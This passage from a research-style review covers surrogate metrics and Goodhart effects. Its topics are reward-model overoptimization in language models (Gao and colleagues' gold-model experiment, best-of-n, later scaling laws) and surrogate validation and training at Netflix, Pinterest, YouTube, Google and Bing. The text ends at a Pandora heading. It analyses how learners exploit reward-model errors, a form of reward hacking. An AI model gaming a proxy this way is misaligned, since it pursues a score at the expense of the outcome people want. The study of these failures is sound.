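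Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of a chat model's answers looked roughly normal, and a directed search for high-scoring text found only modest gains, in strings that the chat model would almost never produce. They take this as evidence of light tails. However, they also think the errors probably depend on the true quality of the answer, in which case their reassuring theorem does not apply. A retention surrogate would be harder to check, since someone would have to try extreme changes and wait for the retention figures.

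### The gold-model experiment of 2022

Developers often train a language model by asking people which of two answers they prefer, fitting a reward model to those choices, and then optimizing the language model against the reward model's score. Seeing when this goes wrong would require people's opinions at every stage, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the people with a "gold" reward model and treated its preferences as the truth. This model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

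The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. As surrogates for it, the researchers trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model against each surrogate in two ways. Best-of-$n$ selection samples $n$ answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest surrogate score, without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

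Under both methods the gold score rose and later fell while the surrogate score went on rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If the score peaked at 100 drafts, the whole gain would be lost at about 5 million. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data from up to 1,000 drafts, and it then fit the results of a test with 60,000.

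Normally distributed random error cannot explain why the gold score fell, because with such error the gold score would have kept rising with the surrogate. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leads to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, but they ran no experiment to isolate this cause.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores fell less under optimization. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

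Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to produce the same rise or fall in score. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is useful for tracking one method but should not be used to compare methods. A policy can change a lot without affecting either score, or change slightly in a way that exploits a flaw.

### Replications and revisions

The reinforcement-learning curve also fits results from methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge in place of a gold model. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic function of the divergence.

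Later theory explains why best-of-$n$ can get worse with more drafts. Selecting from $n$ drafts makes any answer at most $n$ times as likely as before, so the coverage coefficient $C$ is at most $n$, and the earlier limit on the learner's average error, $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, becomes $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. A larger set of drafts is more likely to include a good answer, but it also loosens this limit. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that in some cases the loss does grow about as fast as $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. In its experiments on grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as $n$ increased.

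The same paper concluded that best-of-$n$ is generally not the best possible method, even with a well-chosen $n$. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a different conclusion by using different measures. They judge a method by how often its answer beats an ordinary one, and a reward model by how often it ranks two ordinary answers in the wrong order. By these measures, best-of-$n$ is optimal with a well-chosen $n$, but when $n$ is too large it still selects bad answers that the reward model overrates.

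Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the attainable gain grows like $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence the learner may use. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, further optimization adds no gain and may do harm. While data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising $M$ to the fourth power, for instance from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

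Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward models, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and $\sqrt{M}$ explained only 80%. The results are therefore stronger evidence against fast growth than for one exact formula. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed a third of the labels. They did not use human preferences or train a policy.

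Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, did train language models against their surrogates, and their results bear most directly on validation. They trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on Reddit votes to predict which of two stories readers prefer. They then trained smaller judges to agree with the gold judge, and used them to train the story writers. Some of the smaller judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and others gave only the verdict. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed test set. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writer trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak score from the gold judge. Among reasoning judges, a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3%.

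A company that picked its judge by accuracy on past data would have picked the judge that was worse for training in most of these cases. Some of the seven gaps are small, and only five are clearly larger than chance. The gold judge also gives only verdicts, so its preferences may resemble those of the other verdict-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the stories, it preferred those from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split.

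Their results also qualify the finding that the size of the language model hardly matters. Under reasoning judges, a writer with 8 billion parameters peaked at around training step 130, and one with 4 billion at around step 320. The larger writer may have peaked earlier because it found the judge's weaknesses sooner, but the experiment does not establish this.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded a language model for citations, legal jargon and length as it answered yes-or-no legal questions, and they measured true performance against known correct answers. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the share of responses with an answer in the required form fell from 90% to 11%. Responses grew until they hit the length limit, which cut off the final line where the answer belonged. Nobody had validated this surrogate, so the result is weak evidence about validated ones.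 It does show that training can remove a behavior that was almost always present at the start if the score gives no credit for it.

### Applying the results to retention

The music service can expect the same general pattern if its surrogate has errors that a learner can find. Early optimization may bring real gains, but the surrogate won't show when they end. Early success is therefore hard to interpret, because a service that optimizes gently and finds after six months that retention has risen may still be on the rising part of the curve.

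*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance without a mathematical description of how the surrogate differs from the goal. The successful forecast from 1,000 drafts to 60,000 suggests that this claim is too strong when the target can be measured. But Gao and colleagues fitted their curve to gold scores. To do the same, the music service would have to measure retention at several levels of optimization pressure. Each measurement would take six months, and the service's users and catalogue would change in the meantime. Gao and colleagues' values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the peak divergence would not help the service, since they already differ between two ways of optimizing the same language model.

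The surrogates in these experiments also had better training data than a platform's would. Gao and colleagues trained their reward models on tens of thousands of noise-free comparisons between answers from the language model itself. A platform has fewer long experiments to train on, their results are noisier, and they may not include the kinds of changes its learner makes.

A gold model is itself a stand-in, and Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out any difference between the labels and what people really want. Similarly, even a perfect prediction of first-week listening will leave out anything that matters for retention but isn't reflected in that listening.

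The gold model's preferences also don't change in response to the learner. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender whose users do change. Each user has a fixed underlying taste, but what they ask for drifts toward what the recommender has shown them. The measure used to choose the recommender's settings underestimates this drift because it gives the underlying taste the same weight as 50 past recommendations, when the true figure is five. Across 100,000 random settings, the measure correlates with the true goal at 0.8. But the setting that scores highest on the measure scores 986 on the true goal, while the best available setting scores 56,539. The simulation is deliberately simple, and they do not offer it as compelling evidence about real platforms.

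## Netflix: surrogates checked on past tests and then used for training

Netflix can't compute its long-term outcome the way a researcher computes a gold score, but it has run enough long tests to compare its surrogates with two months of real use, and the surrogates did well. In 2026 Netflix also described a recommender that it trains with learned surrogates, but there is much less published evidence on how well surrogates work for training.

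### Fourteen days against sixty-three

Zhang and colleagues drew their 200 tests from Netflix's work on personalization algorithms, which decide what each member sees. The tests had 1,098 arms, or versions under test. For each arm, the researchers compared the effect measured over 63 days with the effect they would have predicted from the first 14 days.

Their surrogate is a linear autosurrogate. If $Y_{it}$ is the outcome for member $i$ on day $t$, the prediction of that member's 63-day average is

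$$\hat\mu_i = \hat\beta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{14} \hat\beta_t Y_{it}.$$

Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights using either the same members' behaviour before the test or data from a similar test. Either way, the errors averaged roughly zero across arms, but large errors were more common than under a normal distribution. These large errors matter little when a team reads one test, but they matter more when it searches many candidates for the highest score.

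The 14-day and 63-day readings agreed about 95% of the time on whether an effect was clearly positive, clearly negative or inconclusive. The precision of 79% and recall of 65% apply only to launches, meaning arms with a clearly positive effect. The paper's abstract presents both figures as if they were recall. No arm that would have been launched based on the surrogate had a clearly negative effect at day 63.

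Two-week tests may be worthwhile even though a recall of 65% means missing about a third of the good changes. Netflix would need about 53% more tests to collect the same gains, and the shorter cycle leaves room for up to four times as many. This assumes that the additional ideas are as good as the existing ones and that the gains are additive. Zhang and colleagues concede that Netflix probably couldn't use all the extra capacity.

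The agreement rate overstates how well the surrogate detects effects, because most arms had no clear effect. About 79% had none at day 63, so a rule that declared every arm inconclusive would have agreed with the long-term reading 79% of the time without using any data. The surrogate found no clear effect in about 86.5% of arms, so it missed a clear day-63 effect in at least 7.5% of arms, or about 82. It therefore detected at most 64% of the clear effects (13.5 of every 21). These shares also cap the agreement at 92.5%, so at least one of the published figures must be slightly off.

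Some of the agreement between the 14-day and 63-day estimates is also built in, because both come from the same members and share 14 days of data. Suppose a new algorithm has no effect, and any two days of a member's viewing have a correlation of 0.3. Across many such tests, the two estimates would still have a correlation of 0.94, because both reflect the same chance differences between the groups. This correlation can help a company predict what a 63-day test would have shown, but it isn't evidence that the surrogate predicts the algorithm's effect on members.

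### Subtracting the noise that two measures share

Shared noise is a bigger problem when a company fits a surrogate across experiments. To show its effect, Sigerson and colleagues suggest randomly reshuffling the group labels in real experiments, so that no "treatment" can have had an effect. A scatterplot of these placebo experiments will still show strong relations between metrics that are correlated among users.

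Bibaut and colleagues give the size of the distortion. Let $n$ be the number of users in each experiment, half of them in each group. Then

$$E[\hat\Sigma] = \Lambda + \frac{4}{n}\,\Omega.$$

Here $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the estimated effects on the surrogate and the long-term outcome, $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the true effects, and $\Omega$ is the covariance matrix of the two measures across individual users. The slope a company fits is the covariance in $\hat\Sigma$ divided by the variance of the surrogate effects. Adding more experiments of the same size makes $\hat\Sigma$ more precise but does not change the second term.

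In the music service example, suppose the true effects on weekly listening have a standard deviation of 0.02 hours across experiments, and each extra hour adds 0.4 points of retention. Across users, the standard deviations are 5 hours for listening and 40 points for retention, with a correlation of 0.3. The true effects on listening then have a variance of 0.0004 and a covariance of 0.00016 with the true effects on retention. With a million users per experiment, noise adds 0.0001 to the variance and 0.00024 to the covariance. The fitted slope is the total covariance divided by the total variance, 0.0004/0.0005 = 0.8, which is twice the true value. The table repeats the calculation for other true slopes and for larger experiments.

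| True slope | Fitted slope, 1 million users each | Fitted slope, 15 million users each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| −0.4 | 0.16 | −0.35 |

In the bottom row, changes that add listening reduce retention, yet the smaller experiments give a positive slope. Clickbait could produce this pattern.

Because $\Omega$ describes ordinary users, the company can estimate it from its whole user base, subtract $4\Omega/n$ from $\hat\Sigma$, and compute the slope from what remains. In the example, this correction restores 0.4, 0 and −0.4, apart from estimation error. It assumes that $\Omega$ is the same in every experiment, and Bibaut and colleagues offer a slower leave-one-out method for when it isn't. On Netflix data, subtraction reduced the typical bias in the covariance by about 63%, measured against the same correction applied to the full-size experiments. The result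 therefore shows that the method recovers from small experiments roughly what it would find in large ones. Netflix teams use this method to build surrogates.

Even a corrected slope describes only the kinds of changes that Netflix tested. If changes also affect the long-term outcome directly, the slope recovers the part of the effect that runs through the surrogate only if the direct effects are unrelated to the effects on the surrogate across experiments. Training can break this condition. In the like-button example, the learner raised likes mostly through prompting, which also caused the harm.

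Bibaut and colleagues show that if the true relation is a curve, the slope approximates an average of the curve's steepness at the levels users start from, with an error that grows with the size of the effects. They assume small effects, which is reasonable for ordinary A/B tests, but a learner that accumulates thousands of small adjustments can end up well outside that range.

### Choosing a launch rule from 123 tests

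Netflix used these methods to build a new surrogate as a weighted sum of several metrics. Chou and colleagues then estimated whether using it to decide launches would have improved long-term results. The surrogate was meant to inform future tests of changes inside the product that aim to raise engagement, such as better recommendation algorithms, so they selected 123 similar past tests. For each launch rule, they added up the long-term gains from the arms that would have been launched under it. The old rule was to launch the arm with the largest clear gain on the old surrogate. One new rule did the same with the new surrogate. Another was to launch the arm with the largest gain on the new surrogate, provided that either surrogate had clearly risen.

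They estimated that the either-surrogate rule would have increased total long-term gains by about 33%, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Netflix adopted the rule anyway because the potential gain was large and the change was easy to make. By February 2025 it had computed the new surrogate for 257 tests. Netflix researchers have since worked on blending a surrogate with the long-term metric instead of choosing between them.

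Without the user-splitting correction for the winner's curse, the either-surrogate rule looked far better than launching by the new surrogate alone, but with the correction the two rules looked about equally good.

The 33% is an estimate of what the rule would have done in the 123 past tests. Chou and colleagues do not report the long-term gains from the 257 tests in which Netflix computed the surrogate. Splitting the users of each test protects only against luck. The same interventions appear on both sides of the split, so it can't test how the rule would perform on a different kind of intervention.

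Chou and colleagues also assume that the effects in one test don't depend on which changes the company launched after other tests. They think this is reasonable at Netflix, where teams in many areas test modest changes planned long in advance. The assumption is much less reasonable for a learner, because each adjustment starts from the result of the previous ones.

### How rare are reversals?

The Netflix study is among the main public evidence for the workshop's view that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. Sigerson and colleagues also cite a 2012 paper in which Microsoft researchers looked for an experiment whose clear result later became a clear result in the opposite direction, and found none. Google researchers likewise found that the short-run effect is usually a reasonable guide to at least the direction of the long-run effect. The size of the effect is less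 stable. When Pinterest tested badges, daily users rose by 7% soon after the start, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%.

Microsoft's criterion would miss many real reversals because it required both results to be statistically significant. A change that clearly raised use at first and then reduced it by an amount too small to detect would not count. Netflix found no reversals, but that doesn't rule them out. The surrogate clearly rose or fell in about 148 arms. If it rose in half of those, finding no clear reversals among the 74 would still be compatible with a true reversal rate of up to about 4%.

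The workshop participants acknowledged that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time. Long experiments are expensive, and companies tend to reserve them for their most important changes. The recorded reversals, several of them from Facebook and YouTube, mostly involve content quality. For ordinary launches, though, independent reports from several large companies agree with one another and are hard to dismiss.

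### GenRec: weighting what the recommender learns from

Launch decisions use a surrogate to judge changes people have made. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix recommender that uses surrogates in training. GenRec is built on a large language model, which reads a member's viewing history, device and time of day as text and scores every title in the catalogue in a single pass. Netflix ranks titles by these scores.

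Each training example pairs a member's history $x_i$ with a title $a_i$ that the member went on to watch at length or rate highly. The ranking part of the training loss has the form

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i w_i \log p_\theta(a_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the title. With every $w_i$ equal to 1, the model would simply learn to predict what members choose. Li and colleagues were concerned that a model trained that way would favour binge-watching over discovery, or immediate clicks over retention. They therefore take the weights from separate reward models, which estimate from historical data how strongly a given kind of engagement correlates with long-term outcomes. A play gets a larger weight if plays like it tend to precede members returning to the service, exploring more of the catalogue or staying engaged. Other reward models shift the balance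 among films, series, games and live events to suit Netflix's business aims.

For a group of members with identical histories, the loss is lowest when the model's probability for each title $a$ is proportional to $w(a)\,q(a)$, where $w(a)$ is the title's weight and $q(a)$ is its share of the group's past plays. If title A had 60% of the plays and a weight of 1, and title B had 40% and a weight of 3, a model that minimizes the loss would give A a probability of one third and B two thirds.

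This optimization is mild. In the example, the coverage coefficient is about 1.3, so the reward models' root-mean-square error could be at most 14% higher under the new probabilities than on past plays. A high weight would have no effect on a title that nobody in the group had played.

The effect is stronger in deployment than in this calculation, because a ranker puts the highest score first, so B takes A's place at the top. Netflix also retrains this stage of the model frequently on recent behaviour. If members' plays shifted to match the model's probabilities and the weights stayed the same, B's share would rise from 67% to 86% after a second round and 95% after a third. Li and colleagues do not report whether anything like this happens.

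Full reinforcement learning would optimize the model more strongly against the surrogates and tie it less closely to members' past choices. In preliminary experiments, Li and colleagues found that such methods brought further gains over supervised training. They postponed using them because the training is expensive, and chose weighting for its simplicity, stability and lower cost. They do not list the risk that a learner might exploit the reward models' errors among their reasons.

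In an offline comparison, GenRec ranked the titles that members went on to choose slightly higher than Netflix's existing ranker did (by 1.6% on a standard measure). It used about one fortieth as many labelled examples in this stage of training. Netflix then gave it about 10% of traffic for four weeks. Li and colleagues report statistically significant gains on short-term and long-term metrics, including a 0.006% gain on the company's core metric, which they don't name.

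Four weeks is less than half of the 63 days that Zhang and colleagues treated as long-term, so Netflix measured its long-term metrics early, whatever they were, and the paper reports no later follow-up. GenRec also differed from the old ranker in its architecture, inputs and training data, and Li and colleagues report no comparison with the weights switched off. The test is good evidence that the new recommender did no large short-term harm and probably some good. It can't show that the surrogates helped, or that they still predicted retention after the model was trained on them.

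### Pinterest: a penalty that hurt occasional users

Pinterest tested its surrogates more directly. Its users browse images called pins, which they can open for a closer look, save, or use to find related pins. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, looked for behaviour within a visit that predicts whether somebody will become a regular user. They recorded one day's behaviour for users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of such users were then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks.

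A statistical model trained on this data could tell the groups apart moderately well. Given one user who became active and one who did not, it ranked the active one higher 65% to 70% of the time. Saving pins and following long chains of related pins were signs that a user would become active. Some other signals depended on how the researchers adjusted them. For example, briefly looking at many different topics seemed to be a good sign, but became a bad one after they adjusted for how many pins a person had seen.

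All of this evidence compares users with one another, so it has the free-time problem from the start. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues call it observational rather than causal, but they used it to narrow hundreds of candidates to a few worth testing.

The resulting rewards credit a recommendation for what happens later in the visit. For one of them, if $r_i$ is the value of the $i$-th action after the recommendation, with points for saves, downloads and screenshots, the reward is

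$$R = \sum_i \gamma^{\,i-1} r_i,$$

where $\gamma$ is at most 1 and gives less credit to later actions. Another reward penalizes pins that people open and almost immediately close. A third favours pins outside a person's established interests that the person nevertheless engages with. For the first two, the ranking model learns to predict the rewarded or penalized behaviour, and its predictions enter a weighted sum with predictions of immediate actions. Engineers choose the weights to improve retention-related metrics while keeping immediate engagement level. For new interests, they instead doubled the weight of the relevant training examples.

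The penalty for quick closes is the most informative case. The researchers compared several definitions of a quick close offline and used the results to choose one for launch, which counted any pin closed within a second without further action. Overall metrics on the home feed improved, but when the researchers measured for longer, they found retention and engagement falling among people who use Pinterest less often. The change had sent more people from the home feed into chains of related pins, but it had also taken activity away from other parts of the service.

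Further analysis suggested that a one-second cutoff was too long for occasional users. Their chance of a useful follow-up action rose sharply at about half a second, compared with about one second for regular users. The single cutoff therefore penalized some pins that occasional users had found worthwhile. A month-long test of separate cutoffs and retuned weights showed 0.16% more successful sessions, and the trends in daily and weekly users were positive for both groups. The paper gives no figures for the earlier decline or for the length of the measurement that revealed it.

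When Pinterest trained on a surrogate that had passed an offline check, the surrogate failed for some users, though the averages looked fine. These users are a real counterpart to the invented listeners close to burnout. The researchers found the problem because they kept measuring and looked at the groups separately.

Most of the home-feed tests gave 1.5% of traffic to the new version for three to four weeks. One successful version of the reward for later actions raised the number of weekly users by about 0.1%, and a similar change to notifications raised it by about 0.11%. These gains in weekly users are more persuasive than the gains in successful sessions. Pinterest counts a session as successful if it includes a save, a download or another such action, and the model had been trained to produce some of those actions. The number of weekly users is a separate outcome, closer to what Pinterest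 cares about. So Wang, Ryzner and colleagues did measure a form of retention after training, but over weeks rather than months.

A company could at least use a longer horizon when choosing the surrogate. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, an earlier Google paper, looked for behaviour that predicted more frequent visits five months later among people who had started out visiting equally often, then used that behaviour as rewards in a recommender. But the old records cover only the relation before training. To learn whether it still held after training, a company would have to wait another five months.

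### YouTube: agents that rewrite the reward

At Netflix and Pinterest, engineers choose the surrogate and the learner optimizes it. YouTube has begun to automate the choice as well. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that propose changes to YouTube's video recommender. These agents are programs in which a language model, mainly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, plans and carries out a task in steps.

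One agent works offline. It examines logs of user behaviour, forms a hypothesis (for example, that people watch shared videos for longer) and writes code for a new reward. It compares rewards using another surrogate, a separate offline measure such as how well the recommender's predictions correlate with long watches. It can't compare them by how accurately the recommender learns to predict them, because a reward based only on clicks would score higher than one that includes satisfaction just because it is easier to predict.

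A second agent selects the most promising candidates for live tests on what the company calls its north star metrics, the ones it ultimately cares about. The results go into a journal that both agents consult, so the offline agent can avoid directions that scored well on its own measure but failed with real users. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the results at the end.

The paper gives the most space to a reward change by the agents that multiplied the existing formula by a new factor for whether a person is actively engaging with the site. This change raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% (95% interval 0.02% to 0.08%) and a metric for the part of the site under test by 0.17%. Separately, the system used live results alone to tune four numbers in an existing reward in two weeks, after engineers had failed for months to find settings that improved both metrics. This tuning also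 raised the YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% (interval 0.01% to 0.08%).

The agents run about 100 experiments a week, while the human workflow runs between one and ten. If 100 changes had no effect, two or three would still show a statistically significant gain at the usual 5% level. The local gains are so large relative to their intervals that luck is not a plausible explanation. The YouTube-wide gain from tuning is more doubtful, because its interval comes close to zero and the system picked the change from many. Wang, Wu and colleagues do not report remeasuring the selected changes on new users, a step that Chou and colleagues' method includes.

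The live tests guard against a reward that scores well only on the offline measure. How well they work depends on how long they run, which the paper does not state, though it describes feedback on user satisfaction as arriving over days or weeks. The paper also does not name the north star metrics or report any measurements from months after a launch. If YouTube reads those metrics after a few weeks, they are themselves surrogates for later outcomes, and the second agent is now selecting on them about a hundred times a week.

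## Google, Bing and Pandora: advertising revenue as a surrogate

A company that sells advertising can measure its revenue within hours of a change, so short-run revenue is an easy autosurrogate for long-run revenue. The specialists at the workshop warned that it may be a poor one on platforms where engagement and revenue conflict in the short term. Sigerson and colleagues list "hyper monetization" in games, which brings in money at first but then loses players, as a case where short-run and long-run effects are more likely to have opposite signs. Search engines and radio services face a similar tradeoff when they decide how many ads to show.

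### Why more ads raise revenue at first

Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, write revenue as a product:

$$\text{revenue} = \text{visits} \times \frac{\text{ads shown}}{\text{visit}} \times \frac{\text{clicks}}{\text{ad shown}} \times \frac{\text{price}}{\text{click}}.$$

Showing more ads raises the number of ads per visit immediately, but the other terms can take months to change. People may learn to overlook the ads (ad blindness) or visit less often. If the ads become less effective, advertisers may drop out and the price of a click may fall.

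*Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about Google's research on the subject, explains that showing more ads also lowers their average quality, because the site has to use worse ads from its stock. People then look at and click on ads less, and come back less often.

Suppose a search engine shows two ads per search, people click on 4% of them, and each click earns $1. Revenue is 8 cents per search. The company adds a third, less relevant ad, and the average click rate drops to 3.5%. In a two-week test, revenue rises 31% to 10.5 cents per search. Over the next few months, people learn to skip the ads, and the click rate drops to 2.8%. Revenue is now 8.4 cents per search, only 5% above the original. If people also search 6% less often, the company earns about 1% less than it did with two ads.

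### How Google measured what users learn

Google's search-ads group published its methods in *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) and summarized them in a blog post, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang). Running an ordinary test for several months and watching how the difference between the groups changed did not work well. The immediate effect of a change varies with the season and with other system updates, and even small variations can hide what users have learned. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to remove these variations with a statistical model, so they changed the design of the experiment.

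Write $m(v,h)$ for the click rate of people who see version $v$ today and have mostly seen version $h$ until now. With $A$ for the old version and $B$ for the new one, the difference between the groups in a long test splits into two parts:

$$m(B,B)-m(A,A) = \underbrace{[m(B,A)-m(A,A)]}_{\text{immediate effect}} + \underbrace{[m(B,B)-m(B,A)]}_{\text{learned effect}}.$$

In the example, the immediate effect is −0.5 percentage points and the learned effect is −0.7.

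One way to isolate learning is to add a post-period. After several months of the test, Google gives both groups version $A$, so any remaining difference, $m(A,B)-m(A,A)$, comes from what they saw before. But researchers can't measure this difference until the test is over.

Google's other design measures the learned effect every day. One group sees version $B$ throughout the experiment. Each day Google also draws a new random sample from a large pool of users who almost always see version $A$, and shows them version $B$ for that day only. Both groups see the same page, but only the first group is used to it, so the difference between them is the learned effect $m(B,B)-m(B,A)$. Google calls this the cookie-cookie-day comparison because it identifies users by cookies, small files stored in the browser.

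Hohnhold and colleagues ran negative controls and checked that larger changes produced larger effects, to test whether the comparison was picking up some peculiarity of people who keep the same cookie for months. They also point out that ad quality predicted the learned effects, which would be surprising if those effects were an artifact of the cookies. However, the studies focus on how likely people are to click, and someone who stops searching has no click rate. Measuring how many people leave requires a separate comparison of visits.

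Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number of ads and the way Google ranked them. In each case the click rate moved toward a new level, and curves of the form

$$L_i(t) = L_i(\infty)\left(1-e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

fitted reasonably well. Here $L_i(t)$ is the learned effect of change $i$ after time $t$, and all ten changes share the same $\tau$. If $\tau$ were 60 days, users would have completed 39% of their learning after one month and 78% after three. A shared rate is convenient, because a company can then estimate the final effect of a similar change from a partial one. Some of the ten curves rose: people who saw better ads became more willing to click, which Google calls ad sightedness.

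### Predicting the learning from ad quality

A study of this kind typically takes about three months, which is too long for most decisions, so Google built a model that predicts the learned effect from measures available in a short test. Hohnhold and O'Brien found that this effect depended mainly on the relevance of the ads people had seen or clicked and the quality of the pages those ads led to. The model lets a team weigh a short-run gain in revenue against the expected later fall in clicking. Google used it to define its criterion for judging tests and as an objective for optimizing the ads system.

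The long-term studies also found strong user learning on phones, which led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

Google's model covers changes to which ads appear and how many, but not changes to the interface, because Google found the effects of interface changes much harder to model. Google also had very few data points, because each one required a whole long-term study.

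With so few studies, a team can also easily overestimate its model's accuracy. The usual check, cross-validation, sets aside some of the data, fits the model to the rest and measures its error on the part set aside. But several of Google's studies tested similar changes. If three studies each add a few ads to the page, a model fitted to two of them can predict the third well because all three are nearly the same. Its error on an unfamiliar change may be much larger. Hohnhold and colleagues recommend keeping similar studies together when splitting the data, and choosing simple models that people can interpret. Any company that validates a surrogate on a collection of related experiments has the same problem.

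The 2022 blog post generalizes from Google's result to conclude that most websites show too many ads to maximize their long-term profits. Hohnhold and O'Brien say only that a focus on user satisfaction could help reduce the number of ads on the internet with a neutral or even positive long-term effect on business. LinkedIn's results support the more cautious claim. Yan and colleagues used Google's daily design on the LinkedIn feed, varying the minimum gap between ads from three to nine while holding ad quality constant. Over about three months, they found a learned effect on clicks and revenue, but it was much smaller than the immediate effect, and more ads still generally brought in more revenue.

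This result may be too reassuring, because most of the learned effects were still growing when the researchers reported them, and they were largest among less active members, who take longer to notice a change. On the other hand, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, argue that people are less sensitive to ads than to being charged money, and offer this as one reason most platforms rely on advertising. Short-run revenue can evidently predict the direction of the long-run effect on one service but not on another.

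### Bing: worse results, more searches

Kohavi, Deng and colleagues report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012) that a fault in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave people very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Microsoft's executives had made share of all searches and revenue per search two of Bing's top goals, so the fault looked like a large improvement by both measures.

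The explanation is simple. People who can't find an answer search again, and when the ordinary results are bad, the ads look better by comparison. To find a safer measure, Kohavi and colleagues broke down the number of queries in a month:

$$\text{queries} = \text{users} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}.$$

The number of users can't be used to evaluate an experiment, because the design determines how many people are in each group. Queries per session, where a session ends after 30 minutes of inactivity, are ambiguous, since a fall can mean that people found what they wanted sooner or that they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore chose sessions per user as the key metric to increase, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. They also advised against judging a test by revenue unless measures such as sessions per user hold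 up.

Total queries per user can mislead because they can rise even when people come back less often. If a fault raises queries per session from 2.0 to 2.3 and lowers sessions per user from 10 to 9.6, the total rises from 20 to about 22.

Kohavi and colleagues infer that Bing would eventually have lost users to the fault, comparing it to a shop that raises its prices. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) offers better evidence, from a test in which Microsoft made search results worse on purpose. From January to March 2011, Microsoft gave about half of 2.2 million users an older, less sophisticated ranking algorithm. This changed at least one of the top ten results for almost every query, but often left the top three unchanged.

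Queries per session rose by more than 2% on the first day. Sessions per user also rose for the first three days, then began to fall. The difference in sessions per user did not become statistically significant until almost two weeks into the test, so the early rise may have been chance. A team that stopped after a week would have seen no clear warning in this metric, which is the one Kohavi and colleagues recommend.

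Other measures responded faster. The share of queries that led to a click and a stay of more than 30 seconds dropped as soon as the results got worse. Queries per session would also have been a good early warning, provided the team counted a rise as bad. So the company could have known within days that something was wrong, but it had to understand what the measures meant for someone searching.

Song and colleagues measured a small long-run harm. Over the 47 days, people with the worse results searched on an average of 4.500 days, compared with 4.515 for the others, a difference of 0.3%. They found no sign that more people had abandoned the search engine. Many of the treated users rarely saw a noticeably worse page, and seven weeks may be too short for people to change their habits.

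A large jump in revenue can also be real. Kohavi's later book, also called *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a new layout for ad titles on Bing that set off an automatic alert for suspiciously high revenue. Such jumps usually come from errors like double billing, but this gain was valid. Revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States, without significant harm to the key measures of user experience. Microsoft repeated the experiment several times over a long period. The book's chapter *Introduction and Motivation* adds that Bing weighs revenue against sessions per user and other such measures, because a company judging by revenue alone could fill its site with ads.

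### Pandora: 21 months of different ad loads

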